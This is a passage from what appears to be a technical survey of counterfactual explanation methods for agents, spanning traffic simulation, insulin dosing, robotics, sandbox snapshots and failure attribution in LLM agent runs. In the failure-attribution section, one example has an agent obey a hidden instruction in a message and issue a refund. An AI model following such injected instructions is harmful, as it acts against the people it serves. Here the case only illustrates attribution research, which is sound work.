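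The paper does not test explanations, and two of its findings show why success in training agents may not carry over to them. One is that individual frames contain errors. In eight-decision rollouts of the dinosaur game, 9.9% of the generated frames had a missing or invented obstacle at the setting used in the main experiments. Halving the number of steps for recovering the noise raised the error rate to 34.4%, while doubling it lowered the rate to 3.9% but nearly doubled the computing time. If a player asks whether ducking would have saved the dinosaur, an obstacle that vanishes from one frame can change the answer.

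Kim and colleagues also prove that their algorithm learns from a signal that is correct on average, whichever causal model the edits follow, as long as that model matches the transition probabilities. They confirmed this in RiverSwim, a task in which the agent swims along a row of six positions. The program can list the three possible outcomes of a move in six orders, and agents trained with each order earned almost the same returns.

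However, the order of the listed outcomes would determine the explanation, as in Oberst and Sontag's four-outcome example. Suppose the agent swam left and stayed where it was. If the order is left, stay, right, then swimming right would certainly have moved the agent right, but if the order is stay, left, right, it would certainly have left the agent in place.

### From accurate models to suitable data

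A model that edits a recording can copy the recorded weather, obstacles and traffic, so it doesn't have to predict them. It still has to predict accurately what the action changes, and it needs data to learn that.

Training on pairs of transitions brings back the requirements that a world model was meant to avoid. To obtain two outcomes with the same chance events, a developer needs an environment that can repeat those events, which in practice means a simulator with state restoration and controlled randomness. The developer then has to meet these requirements during training instead of at each explanation, and doing so once may be enough. The learning algorithm's guarantee also has a strict coverage requirement. It needs pairs in which both transitions begin in the same state, because both sides of a branch do too. If the two states are drawn independently from a continuous range, such pairs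 practically never occur and the error bound becomes infinite.

The diffusion method needs no pairs, but its recordings must show what each action does. This condition was easy for Kim and colleagues to meet because they used a game with three actions, where a crash does no harm. They also treat the chance events of each step as independent and leave hidden facts that persist across steps, such as another driver's destination, to future work. Copying the noise one frame at a time is not guaranteed to preserve such a fact.

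Robot data often lack the necessary variety because many collections consist largely of successful demonstrations. They contain many examples of grippers closing on a cup and few of cups slipping, which is a likely reason for the optimistic videos from models trained on them. Adding failures and unsupervised play, as *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* and *PlayWorld* do, addresses that cause directly. Developers of driverless cars cannot collect crashes in the same way. Editing the passenger's journey could leave the rain, the lights and the distant traffic unchanged, but the answer would still depend on how the merging driver would have reacted to a car that stayed in its lane, which the logs seldom show.

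## Traffic, patients, robots and live software that cannot be reset

The methods described so far mostly explain runs that took place in a simulator. When an agent has acted on a road, on a patient, at a workbench or in a company's email system, the analyst must first build a copy of the world as it was at the branch point.

### Rebuilding a road scene from a log

A driverless car records camera images and laser measurements of distance. Software turns these into a state that a traffic simulator can load. It detects the objects in each recording, links detections of the same object over time, and estimates each object's size, position, heading and speed. It then places the objects on a map and sets the traffic lights to their recorded colours.

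The estimates contain errors. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a recorded scene in which measurement noise makes a car appear to hit the edge of the road when it did not, so a simulation started at that moment would begin with a false collision. A manual review found similar cases in about 6% of the validation scenes of a large public dataset.

The log also lacks anything the sensors could not detect, such as a cyclist behind a lorry. AXIS's test scenarios with a hidden vehicle pose the same problem. Later parts of the log can fill some of these gaps. If the cyclist comes into view two seconds after the branch point, she must have been behind the lorry at the branch point, and the analyst can put her there in both branches, as long as the policy cannot observe her while she is hidden. If she turned off before coming into view, both branches will omit her.

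The log also helps in inferring intentions, since it records which exit the slowing driver eventually took. But it doesn't record whether he was watching his mirrors, or what he would have done about a car that stayed in front of him. *ECoSim* (2026) is a traffic simulator that accepts instructions for individual vehicles. To test how well the vehicles follow instructions, it derives the instructions from what the vehicles really did. A counterfactual scene has no such record, so the simulator borrows the behaviour of another vehicle in a similar situation. The resulting traffic may be plausible, but the borrowed behaviour reflects a different driver's intentions.

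### Replaying other drivers or simulating them

Once the scene is set up, the analyst has to decide how the other vehicles will move. The simplest choice is to make them repeat their recorded paths, but this carries a risk, as a hypothetical example shows.

In a recorded journey, a driverless car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) changes lanes while another car follows 20 metres behind at the same speed. The passenger asks what would have happened if the driverless car had stayed in its lane and braked to a stop at 4 m/s². The car behind never slowed down in the recording, because its driver had no reason to brake. If it repeats its recorded path, the gap shrinks by 2t² metres in t seconds, and the cars collide after 3.2 seconds. The table compares this with two drivers who react and then brake at 5 m/s².

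| Car behind | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Repeats its recorded path | Hits the driverless car after 3.2 seconds, travelling 12.6 m/s faster |
| Reacts after 1 second | Stops 10 metres short |
| Reacts after 2 seconds | Hits the driverless car after 3.7 seconds, travelling 6.3 m/s faster |

An explanation based on replay would be that changing lanes avoided a severe crash. With a driver who reacts, a crash happens only if the reaction takes longer than 1.5 seconds, and the log contains no evidence of how long it would take.

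Replay can also make an alternative look too safe. If a driver in the next lane slowed down to let the driverless car in, he will still slow down in a branch where the car does not move over at that point. The car can then use the gap for a later lane change, although no real driver would have left that gap.

For the first second of the example, all three versions are identical because nobody has had time to react. Replay is therefore adequate for very short branches and for vehicles too far away to be affected, so an analyst can replay distant traffic and simulate only nearby vehicles.

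An analyst can infer more from a log that contains a crash. Suppose the driverless car braked at 4 m/s², and the car behind hit it 3.7 seconds later at a speed difference of 6.3 m/s. If tyre marks show that the other driver braked at 5 m/s², he must have taken two seconds to react. An investigator can keep that reaction time and ask whether braking at 3 m/s² would have prevented the crash. In this case, the cars come within five metres of each other but do not touch. This is Pearl's procedure of inferring the unrecorded facts, changing the action and predicting again. It assumes that the driver would have reacted just as quickly to gentler braking and braked just as hard, which the crash cannot confirm.

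### How realistic simulated road users are

Researchers compare models of road users in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to *ECoSim*, each model must simulate up to 128 road users for eight seconds and produce 32 versions of each scene. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines measures of speed and acceleration, distances and collisions between road users, and position on the road.

*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) tested SUMO, a widely used simulator in which vehicles follow hand-written rules. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested drivers that learned by interacting with copies of themselves and compared them with a model that imitates people. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) tested a model whose driving style the user can adjust.

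| Simulated road users | Realism score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules (SUMO) | 0.653 | *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO* |
| Self-play without human data | 0.68 | *Human-like autonomy* |
| Self-play with some human data | 0.725 | *Human-like autonomy* |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 0.755 | *Human-like autonomy* |
| Adjustable driving style | 0.7145 | *Controllable Sim Agents* |

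Small differences in score between papers mean little, because the organisers change how the score is calculated every year. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the 2025 version added a measure of traffic-light violations and changed which road users count towards the time-to-collision measure. SUMO's score comes from the 2024 version.

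More importantly, the score does not test counterfactuals. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), it estimates how likely the recorded human trajectories are under the simulation. A model scores well if it assigns high probability to those trajectories. The recordings do not show how traffic would have responded if a car had braked instead of changing lanes, so the score does not depend on that response.

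A high score can accompany worse driving. The imitation model in the table scored highest but had a worse collision rate than the self-play drivers. In the noisy scene from *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, the faulty log contained a collision with the road edge, and a safer model scored much lower than a less safe one because it avoided that collision. The adjustable model still trailed the leaders mostly on collisions and leaving the road, which its developers attribute to errors accumulating over the eight seconds. These are the events an explanation of a braking decision would mention. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), lists the rate of collisions between simulated vehicles as a separate measure, which may be more informative for explanations than the combined score.

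In traffic, the simulator is usually less reliable than the starting state. An analyst can often recover positions and speeds accurately enough to simulate an alternative for a few seconds, but the outcome depends on how other road users would have reacted, which no log records.

### Alternative insulin doses

Dong and colleagues took their diabetes patients from UVA/PADOVA, a simulator of how insulin, meals and blood glucose interact in type 1 diabetes. An insulin dose can take any value in a range, so the method cannot try every alternative as RACCER does. It needs a measure of how far one sequence of doses is from another:

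D = Σ_i |a_i − a′_i| / (|a_i| + δ)

Here a_i is the recorded dose at step i, a′_i is the alternative, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Changing a dose from 0.05 to 0.06 units adds about 0.2 to the distance. Because the measure is relative, the same 0.01-unit change adds about 1 if the recorded dose was 0.01. If the recorded dose was zero, the contribution depends entirely on the choice of δ.

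The method looks for a trajectory τ′ with a high value of G(τ′) − λD, where G is the total reward and λ sets the penalty for changing the doses. It uses TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, to train a new policy that produces alternatives for a whole set of recorded trajectories, rather than searching separately for each one. The policy receives the penalty only at the end of each run. Dong and colleagues use the average over the trajectories the policy produces as the objective, because the ideal target, the single best one, is hard to optimise.

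In one illustration, the recorded hour earned a reward of 12.8, and an alternative at a distance of 1.13 from it earned 13.7. Over 20 doses, that distance is an average change of about 6% per dose.

A doctor may also want some decisions left alone. In one version of the method, whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL, the simulated patient receives either a fixed dose of 0.03 units or the dose the original policy would give. The new policy controls only the remaining steps.

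The experiments used 18 one-hour test trajectories for diabetes and 12 for Lunar Lander, where the actions are continuous settings of a spacecraft's engines. In the diabetes tests, the method had ten attempts at each trajectory. For comparison, Dong and colleagues reran the original policy from the same starting state without its random exploration. The table shows how often each approach found at least one higher-reward trajectory in Lunar Lander.

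| Lunar Lander | One environment | Three strengths of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| New policy, free to choose every action | 81% | 82% |
| New policy, original policy in the restricted states | 65% | 54% |
| New policy, engine settings of zero in the restricted states | 31% | 42% |
| Original policy, run again | 61% | 50% |

Rerunning the original policy without further training produced a better outcome than the recorded one in at least half of the cases. The success rate is therefore weak evidence that the new actions explain the improvement. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), a summary by Dong, reports a success rate of "over 50–80%" of test cases across the two tasks. That range excludes the weakest version in the table.

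A second test is whether the new policy's gain in reward was worth the extra change in actions, compared with the rerun. For diabetes, the unrestricted version passed in 67% of cases with one virtual patient and 86% with three. The version with the fixed low dose passed in 52% and 65%, and the version that kept the original policy's doses passed in 0% and 41%.

Dong and colleagues note that insulin takes time to work and that its effect lasts. Because the simulation stops after one hour, an alternative with more insulin near the end can look harmless even if glucose would fall afterwards. A longer simulation would include the fall, but later meals and doses would also affect the result.

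### From an accepted simulator to one patient

Dong and colleagues describe UVA/PADOVA as approved by the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, but don't specify for what use. Such an approval is evidence that a simulator suits a particular purpose. If that purpose is to test dosing algorithms before anyone tries them on people, the simulator is good enough if its virtual patients cover the range of real ones, so that a dangerous algorithm harms some of them, even if no virtual patient matches a particular person.

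A counterfactual about one patient needs a virtual patient that matches her. Suppose three virtual patients fit a woman's glucose record equally well, but one extra unit of insulin would lower their glucose by 30, 50 and 70 mg/dL. If her glucose was 130, the extra unit would have left her at 100, 80 or 60. The first two values are safe, but the third is hypoglycaemia, which Dong and colleagues define as anything below 70. The three virtual patients therefore can't show whether the extra unit would have been safe for her, though they would be a sensible panel for testing an algorithm.

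The patient's starting state is also incomplete. The agent in the study receives a glucose reading, its rate of change and the carbohydrates eaten, but not the insulin still active from earlier doses. Two patients can both have a steady glucose of 160, one without active insulin and the other with a large dose about to take effect. More insulin might help the first and endanger the second. The simulator can save the missing values for a virtual patient, but for a real one the analyst has to estimate them from the pump's records and what the patient remembers eating.

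With insulin, the first obstacle is therefore reproducing the starting state, if that state includes the patient's own physiology. Where no physiological simulator exists, the accuracy of the model is the first obstacle, because the analyst has to learn the model from records that may omit important variables, as in Oberst and Sontag's experiment with simulated sepsis patients.

### Putting a physical scene back

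With a robot at a workbench, an experimenter can rebuild the scene and let the robot act again. This requires no simulator, so there is no simulator error, but the scene cannot be restored exactly. A person can return a cup to within a few millimetres of its marked place, but its handle will point in a slightly different direction, and the robot's joints will be warmer. Spilt coffee, torn packaging and broken cups cannot be restored at all. A moving scene is even harder to recreate, because the experimenter would have to release a rolling ball at the right place, speed and spin just as the robot reached its branch point.

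When a robot touches an object, small differences can change the outcome. A fingertip that arrives two millimetres too low may hit the rim of the cup instead of passing over it, and the rest of the run will then have little in common with the original. Physical resets are therefore better for estimating how often an action works than for finding out what would have happened in a particular run. Estimating the success rate still takes many trials. If gripping the handle succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts and gripping the rim in 12 of 20, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −8 to 48.

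A simulated copy can start from the same state every time, but it needs a friction value that cameras cannot measure. Suppose two fingers hold a 300-gram cup from the sides, each pressing with a force of 4 newtons. Friction can support at most 2 × μ × 4 newtons, where μ is the friction coefficient, and the cup weighs 2.94 newtons, so it stays in the grip only if μ is at least 0.37. If the simulator uses μ = 0.40 but the real value is 0.35, it will show a successful lift when the real cup would slip, and an explanation based on that result will be wrong.

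If the robot touched the cup during the recorded run, the analyst may be able to infer the friction from how the cup moved. If it never touched the cup, the analyst can't infer the friction from the record and can say only that the grip would have held if the friction coefficient was above 0.37. The analyst can't return a physical robot scene to the required starting state, and a simulated copy doesn't model contact accurately enough.

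### What a snapshot of a software agent restores

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. A program called the harness sends the model its instructions and the history so far, the model replies with a command, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the history. The harness can easily return to an earlier point in the conversation by deleting the later messages. But Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that this does not restore the files a coding agent has since deleted or remove the packages it has installed.

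Developers often run such commands in a sandbox, such as a container, which isolates a group of programs and gives them their own view of the files, or a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. A full snapshot contains both the files and the memory of the running programs, and both must be captured at the same moment. If only the files are restored, a running program still holds data in memory that is no longer on the disk, while restoring only the memory leaves the program with outdated information about the files.

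Taking these snapshots used to be slow. Dong, Du and colleagues measured two existing sandboxes, which took about a second to save a state and around half a second to restore it. *DeltaBox* saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, because a typical step changes 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the files. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for the language model anyway, and restoring takes about two. At that speed, branching from every step of an agent's run is practical, apart from the expense of the model calls.

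Restoring a sandbox snapshot does not undo changes the agent made outside the sandbox. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, give the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report about it. Restoring the sandbox removes the report, but the database keeps the corrections. An analyst who branches from there would be testing how the agent behaves when the corrections have already been made.

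*Planarian* deals with part of this problem by compensation, which means reversing the agent's changes. It intercepts the agent's requests to a database, stores the original rows before they change, and writes them back when the agent returns to an earlier state. In tests on system and database administration, managing the state added only 1% to 3% to the completion time. Compensation works only if the service has an operation that reverses the change, so it cannot unsend an email. It also covers only the agent's own changes, so it does not undo edits that a web page's owner has made since.

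Guo and colleagues designed the system for recovering from mistakes and trying alternatives, and restoring the database's contents is usually enough for both. Explaining a past decision also requires restoring the rest of the situation in which it was made. If a coworker read the wrong record and replied to it before the reversal, her reply is part of that situation.

The analyst can instead replace outside services with their recorded answers. This works until the agent asks something it didn't ask in the original run, because no answer to it was recorded. Like recorded traffic, recorded services cannot react to a changed action.

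For software agents, the first obstacle is usually recreating the starting state. Inside the sandbox, the simulator is rarely inaccurate, because it runs the same programs that the agent used.

### Identical snapshots and different runs

A snapshot can be incomplete even when its contents pass every check. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could cause differences. The restored snapshots matched the originals byte for byte, but the restored runs departed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

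The snapshots did not include the position in the random number sequence, and all the differences disappeared once the researchers saved and restored it. Comparing the restored copies only with one another would have missed this fault. Five copies restored from the same snapshot, each in a process with the same seed, matched one another in all 24 states, but they all differed from the original in the same way. Checking only the final result of the task would also have missed the fault, because the program kept trying until the tools worked and so produced the same result in every run.

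In a second environment, the researchers restored a database by copying its files back, but the programs kept using a version in memory instead, with no error message. Clearing that version first solved the problem.

### Model calls that do not repeat

The analyst could rerun the agent's policy exactly in the driving and game examples, but may not be able to do so with a language model on a company's servers. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains that outputs can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations affects the last digits, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is processing at the same time. A tiny difference can change one word, which then influences every later word.

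Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model, and none of the four repeated calls they could compare gave the same output. They had set the temperature to 1, so only the seed could have prevented random variation. On a model they ran themselves, all 34 repeated calls gave the same output. The samples are small, but they are consistent with Shah's observation that a local model with a fixed seed can be replayed exactly if it processes one request at a time.

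If the same calls can return different results, a single rerun cannot show what an edit did. Suppose an agent fails, an analyst corrects one of its messages, and the rerun succeeds. The rerun might have succeeded without the correction. To find out whether the correction helped, the analyst has to compare two sets of runs from the same state, one with the correction and one without.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

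Developers want to know which step of a failed run to fix. Many methods ask a language model to read the record and name the step, with poor results. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first published attempts with leading models were right less than 10% of the time on Who&When, a set of failed runs in which people have marked the decisive step. Unclear labels explain part of this. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the cases and found the marked answer uncertain in 14, often because the agents had tried several plans and each had gone wrong at a different step.

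Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, define the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would turn failure into success, and look for it by experiment:

1. Give a language model the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution.
2. At the first step, have it write a minimal correction that does not give away the solution.
3. Put the correction in place of the original action, and run the rest again.
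4. If the run succeeds, mark this step as the decisive error. Otherwise, move on to the next step.

They also take successful runs, damage one step in each, and keep the runs that then fail. This produced more than 2,000 labelled failures from six agent systems and six sets of tasks.

The procedure tends to wrongly identify early steps as the cause of failure. It tests each correction only once, so the label can depend on chance. If an uncorrected rerun would succeed 30% of the time, at least one of the first three reruns will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, even if those steps were faultless. The correction also comes from a model that knows the solution, so it may help the agents without fixing any mistake.

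Zhang and colleagues used the labels to train a small model that identifies the step from a record without rerunning anything. The table shows the model's accuracy on Who&When when it is not given the correct answer to the task.

| Model | Right step, hand-built systems | Right step, automatically built systems |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained model it is based on | 3.45% | 5.56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.44% | 21.90% |
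| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.97% | 38.83% |
| *AgenTracer*'s trained model | 20.68% | 37.30% |

Training improved the small model a great deal, but its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 in the first column is about one case, since that part of the benchmark has fewer than 60 cases. The trained model still identifies the wrong step four times out of five. Even so, its feedback raised the success rates of existing agent systems by 4.8 to 14.2 percentage points.

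*DoVer* treats a suspected cause of failure as a hypothesis and tests it on the failed run. It saves a checkpoint at every step and divides the run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt, a language model suggests what went wrong and rewrites the plan or one instruction from the coordinating agent. The system then restores the checkpoint, makes the edit and continues the run. It does this three times. The hypothesis is validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and refuted if the agents followed the edited instruction in at least two runs but made little or no progress.

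| Tasks | Edited attempts | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (arithmetic) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

The remaining hypotheses were partially validated, meaning the agents got closer to the solution without reaching it. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence of how newer systems would perform.

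Most of the inconclusive cases arose because the agents did not carry out the edit. In one, the edited instruction told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. Such a result leaves the hypothesis untested but shows what the agent lacked. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and better PDF handling, three of the inconclusive cases became solvable.

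Asking a model to criticise and revise the final answer, without going back to an earlier step, fixed none of the 26 failed runs in the mixed GAIA set. That comparison suggests returning to the branch point matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the edit. If a system solves a task in 30% of unedited reruns, at least two of three reruns will succeed 22% of the time, so an edit that did nothing would count as validated about as often as the edits in the table did.

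Shah's method starts by keeping the steps before step k as recorded and letting the model decide step k again, without editing its decision. It continues the run from there many times and measures how often the failure recurs. Redeciding an early, harmless step also lowers the failure rate, because the agent then remakes every later decision too. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the last step at which redeciding still makes a statistically significant difference. If an agent reads a message with a hidden instruction, decides to grant a refund and then issues it, this rule selects the decision, because redeciding only the final action would not prevent the failure.

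Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent decides again. Redeciding from the first step lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%, and redeciding only the second lowers it to 30%. The two effects, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect of 0.91. Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over all combinations of other steps held fixed or redecided. In an artificial example with these probabilities, the method gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact 0.455 each. Shah has tested the method only on artificial examples with known answers, and it does not cover tools with real side effects.

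Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined DoVer, *Causal Agent Replay* and several similar methods, and found that none reports how often an unedited run from a restored state matches the original run. They also warn against editing an agent's history without changing the environment to match. If an agent deleted a file by mistake and the analyst removes only that step from the history, the agent will continue as if the file were still in the sandbox. To learn the full effect of the mistake, the analyst has to branch from a point before the deletion, or restore the file as well as editing the history.

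## Explaining an agent without simulating its environment

When an analyst can neither return to the branch point nor model what follows it, several methods can still explain the agent from sources such as its policy, its own value estimates or its logs. For a car that changed lanes, a redrawn picture of the road can show what would have made it stay in its lane, and its value estimates can show the gain it predicted from changing lanes. Only logs can contain real outcomes of staying in the lane, and only if the car sometimes did so.

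### Redrawing the state so that the agent chooses differently

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, train neural networks to redraw a frame of an Atari game so that the agent would act differently. An encoder compresses the frame into a short code, and a generator redraws the frame from that code and the agent's action probabilities. The analyst gets a counterfactual state by changing the probabilities and keeping the code.

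With this training alone, the generator would ignore the action probabilities, because the code already contains everything needed to redraw the frame. Olson and colleagues therefore add a discriminator, which learns to predict the probabilities from the code, and train the encoder to prevent accurate predictions. The code then keeps the background but loses whatever determines the agent's choice, so the generator has to get that information from the probabilities.

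They tested the pictures on 30 people who were not experts in machine learning. The participants compared two Space Invaders agents with similar scores, one of which could not see its own ship. After watching a video of each agent, 17 participants picked out the flawed one. After studying ten redrawn frames for each agent, 27 did, and 60% also worked out that it couldn't see its ship. None had worked this out from the videos.

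The pictures contain mistakes. One from the game Seaquest shows two submarines, although the player only has one. In a separate test, people rated the realism of the Space Invaders pictures 4.00 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.97 for real frames.

### Translating a state from one action to another

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treat the task as image translation, like turning a horse into a zebra without changing the field behind it. They group the states by the action that the agent chooses in them. If Pacman turned left and the user expected him to turn right, the method translates the frame from the "left" group to the "right" group. Training works as follows:

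1. Run the agent, replacing a fifth of its actions with random ones so that it reaches more varied states. Label each frame with the policy's choice and leave out the frames in which the action was random. Then remove duplicates and balance the groups.
2. Train a generator G that takes a frame s and a desired action a′ and outputs an altered frame G(s, a′).
3. Train a discriminator to judge whether a frame is real and which action the agent would choose in it. The generator improves by producing frames that the discriminator accepts as real and assigns to a′.
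4. Translate the altered frame back to the original action a, and penalise any difference between G(G(s, a′), a) and s. This discourages the generator from changing things that have nothing to do with the choice.

The trained generator produces a frame in about a hundredth of a second. But the discriminator only imitates the agent's choices, and training never runs the agent itself on the generated frames. When Huber and colleagues did so afterwards, the agent chose the desired action in 46% to 70% of the frames, depending on the agent, so the explanation was false for at least three frames in ten. With the older method, the agent chose the desired action in 17% to 28% of the frames.

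An analyst can remove most of these without a simulator, by running the policy once on each picture and discarding the failures. The check is less reliable for agents that take several frames as input. The Pacman agents received four consecutive frames, but the generator produces only one, so Huber and colleagues copied it four times. The agent therefore receives a scene without movement, and might act differently if the ghost in it were approaching.

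### What the pictures taught users

Huber and colleagues tested the method with three Pacman agents. The first pursued blue ghosts, which give the most points. The second received rewards only for eating power pills, and the third received a small reward for every step it survived. Participants saw five decisions by each agent and picked the objects that mattered most to it. They could score up to three points in total.

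| Shown to participants | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original states only | 30 | 0.80 |
| With pictures from the older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| With GANterfactual-RL pictures | 23 | 1.65 |

GANterfactual-RL did significantly better than either alternative, but part of its lead may come from the study's exclusion rules. Each group began with 30 people. Huber and colleagues excluded anyone who never looked at the counterfactuals, a rule that could not apply to the group without them. They also excluded people who gave nonsensical answers or finished very quickly. The GANterfactual-RL group lost seven people and the group without counterfactuals lost none, so the remaining GANterfactual-RL users may have been more attentive.

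Participants then chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. The pictures made no significant difference. The choice depended on the consequences of each agent's behavior, and the answer was counterintuitive because the survival agent lasted about nine times as long as the blue-ghost agent but scored less than half as many points. A picture showing that Pacman would have turned right if a ghost had been absent does not show how many points either agent will score.

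The pictures also didn't make people more satisfied. Those who saw the older method's pictures were significantly less satisfied than those who saw no counterfactuals, and several participants complained about visual errors.

### Fast generation against slow search

The 2026 evaluation of EARL, the library for bike-sharing explanations, compares this approach with three methods that run the environment. Of the 306 states that occurred in CitiBikes, Gajcin and colleagues selected the 100 where the best and worst actions differed most. For each one, the methods had to find a state in which the policy would choose a different action. Any different action counted, which made the task easier than finding a state for a particular action.

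The original version of RACCER searches a tree of possible actions. RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind instead keep a population of 100 action sequences and improve it over 24 generations. RACCER-Advance searches forward from the current state, while RACCER-Rewind changes past actions.

| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
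| GANterfactual-RL | About 14 hours | 0.0007 seconds | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER | None | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

The paper's text gives the training time as around 16 hours, not 14. Either way, the generative method is faster overall only if users request many explanations. In 14 hours, RACCER could produce about 260 explanations and RACCER-Advance about 1,400. RACCER-Advance would have finished the 100 states in the test in about an hour. An operator who wants an immediate answer may still prefer the generative method, because the training happens before anyone asks.

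The plausibility figures come from the three capacity rules described earlier, which limit how many bikes a station can hold, lend or be short of. The methods that run the environment score 100% largely because the simulator produces their states. The 82% for GANterfactual-RL may be too high, because a generated state could contain 20 more bikes than the scheme owns, or combine a snowstorm with the demand of a summer afternoon, and still satisfy all three rules.

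GANterfactual-RL also changes more of the state, altering about 26 of the 38 features on average, while RACCER alters about 12. An operator looking at 26 changes would struggle to see which mattered. Gajcin and colleagues tested no users, so the comparison doesn't show which explanations people would understand better. Gajcin and Dusparic warn that a counterfactual with unrealistic changes can waste users' effort and erode their trust. For example, an operator could waste effort following advice based on an impossible distribution of bikes, and then trust the explanations less.

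### What the agent expected to gain

Reward decomposition doesn't need an alternative state. It divides the agent's value estimate into parts, one for each kind of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Q_c(s, a) is the reward of kind c that the agent expects after taking action a in state s. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide the reward into kinds during training. The agent's network has a separate output for each kind, and the agent chooses the action whose outputs have the highest sum.

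Suppose the driverless car loses one point per second and 1,000 points for a collision. It estimates a 0.1% chance of a collision if it keeps its lane and 0.4% if it changes lanes.

| Expected reward | Keep the lane | Change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Journey time | −52 | −43 |
| Collisions | −1 | −4 |
| Total | −53 | −47 |

The total shows only that the car rates changing lanes six points higher, while the parts show that the change is expected to save nine seconds at a higher risk of a crash, which a passenger may well want to know.

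The parts can also be used to check whether the agent would have chosen differently with different priorities. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives each part a weight and shows that the analyst can change the weights without learning the parts again. If collisions counted four times as much, keeping the lane would score −56 and changing lanes −59, so the car would keep its lane. These scores assume that the new weights affect only this choice and not how the car drives afterwards. A car trained with the new weights might also leave larger gaps, which would change both scores.

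*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) divides the estimate by time as well as by kind of reward, showing how much of each kind the agent expects one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. In the example, this could show that most of the extra collision risk falls in the few seconds of the lane change.

Septon and colleagues tested reward bars on people who had to work out the priorities of agents in a motorway simulation and in Pacman. The bars helped more than a selection of the agents' most important moments. Huber and colleagues note that people who saw such bars earned 60% of the possible score in a task similar to their own, while people who saw GANterfactual-RL pictures earned about half. But the bars require a developer to design the agent for reward decomposition, whereas GANterfactual-RL works on an agent that someone else has already trained.

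Reward bars don't show events, so they can show the car's expected loss of time in its lane but not that a lorry would have merged in front of it. This may be why participants in the COViz studies did best when they saw reward bars and simulated branches together.

### Which rewards bear on a choice

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train extra models alongside the agent instead of changing the agent itself. Each of these influence predictors learns how strongly one source of reward affects a state and action, using the rule

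U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max_a′ U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward from source c on this step, s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. The absolute value turns a penalty into a positive number, so the predictor measures the strength of an influence and not whether it is good or bad.

Because the formula takes a maximum, it assumes that after the current action the agent heads straight for the source of reward, even if that source is a dangerous obstacle. A high value for an obstacle therefore means that the agent could soon reach it, not that its policy is likely to. In the grid world that Alabdulkarim and colleagues used, γ was 0.5 for the predictors and stepping on an obstacle had a penalty of 1, so an obstacle has an influence of 1 if the agent could hit it on this step and 0.25 if the agent could hit it two steps later.

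To explain a decision, the method generates the trajectory the agent would follow and the one that would follow the user's preferred action, then compares the influences along the two. The explanation might be that the lower route passes close to dangerous blue obstacles. Alabdulkarim and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume access to a simulator or a world model to produce the trajectories. The method therefore still needs a simulation to determine where an action leads, and uses the predictors to describe the places along the way. Without a simulator, an analyst could compare the predictors' values for the two actions in the current state, but the study didn't test such explanations.

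In the study, 81 participants each predicted twice whether the agent would go up or down. Of the 21 people who received these explanations, 18 got both predictions right, compared with 14 of the 21 who saw average action values along the two routes, 12 of the 19 who saw a map of state values, and 11 of the 20 who saw no explanation. The group that received these explanations did significantly better, in the statistical sense, only than the group that saw no explanation.

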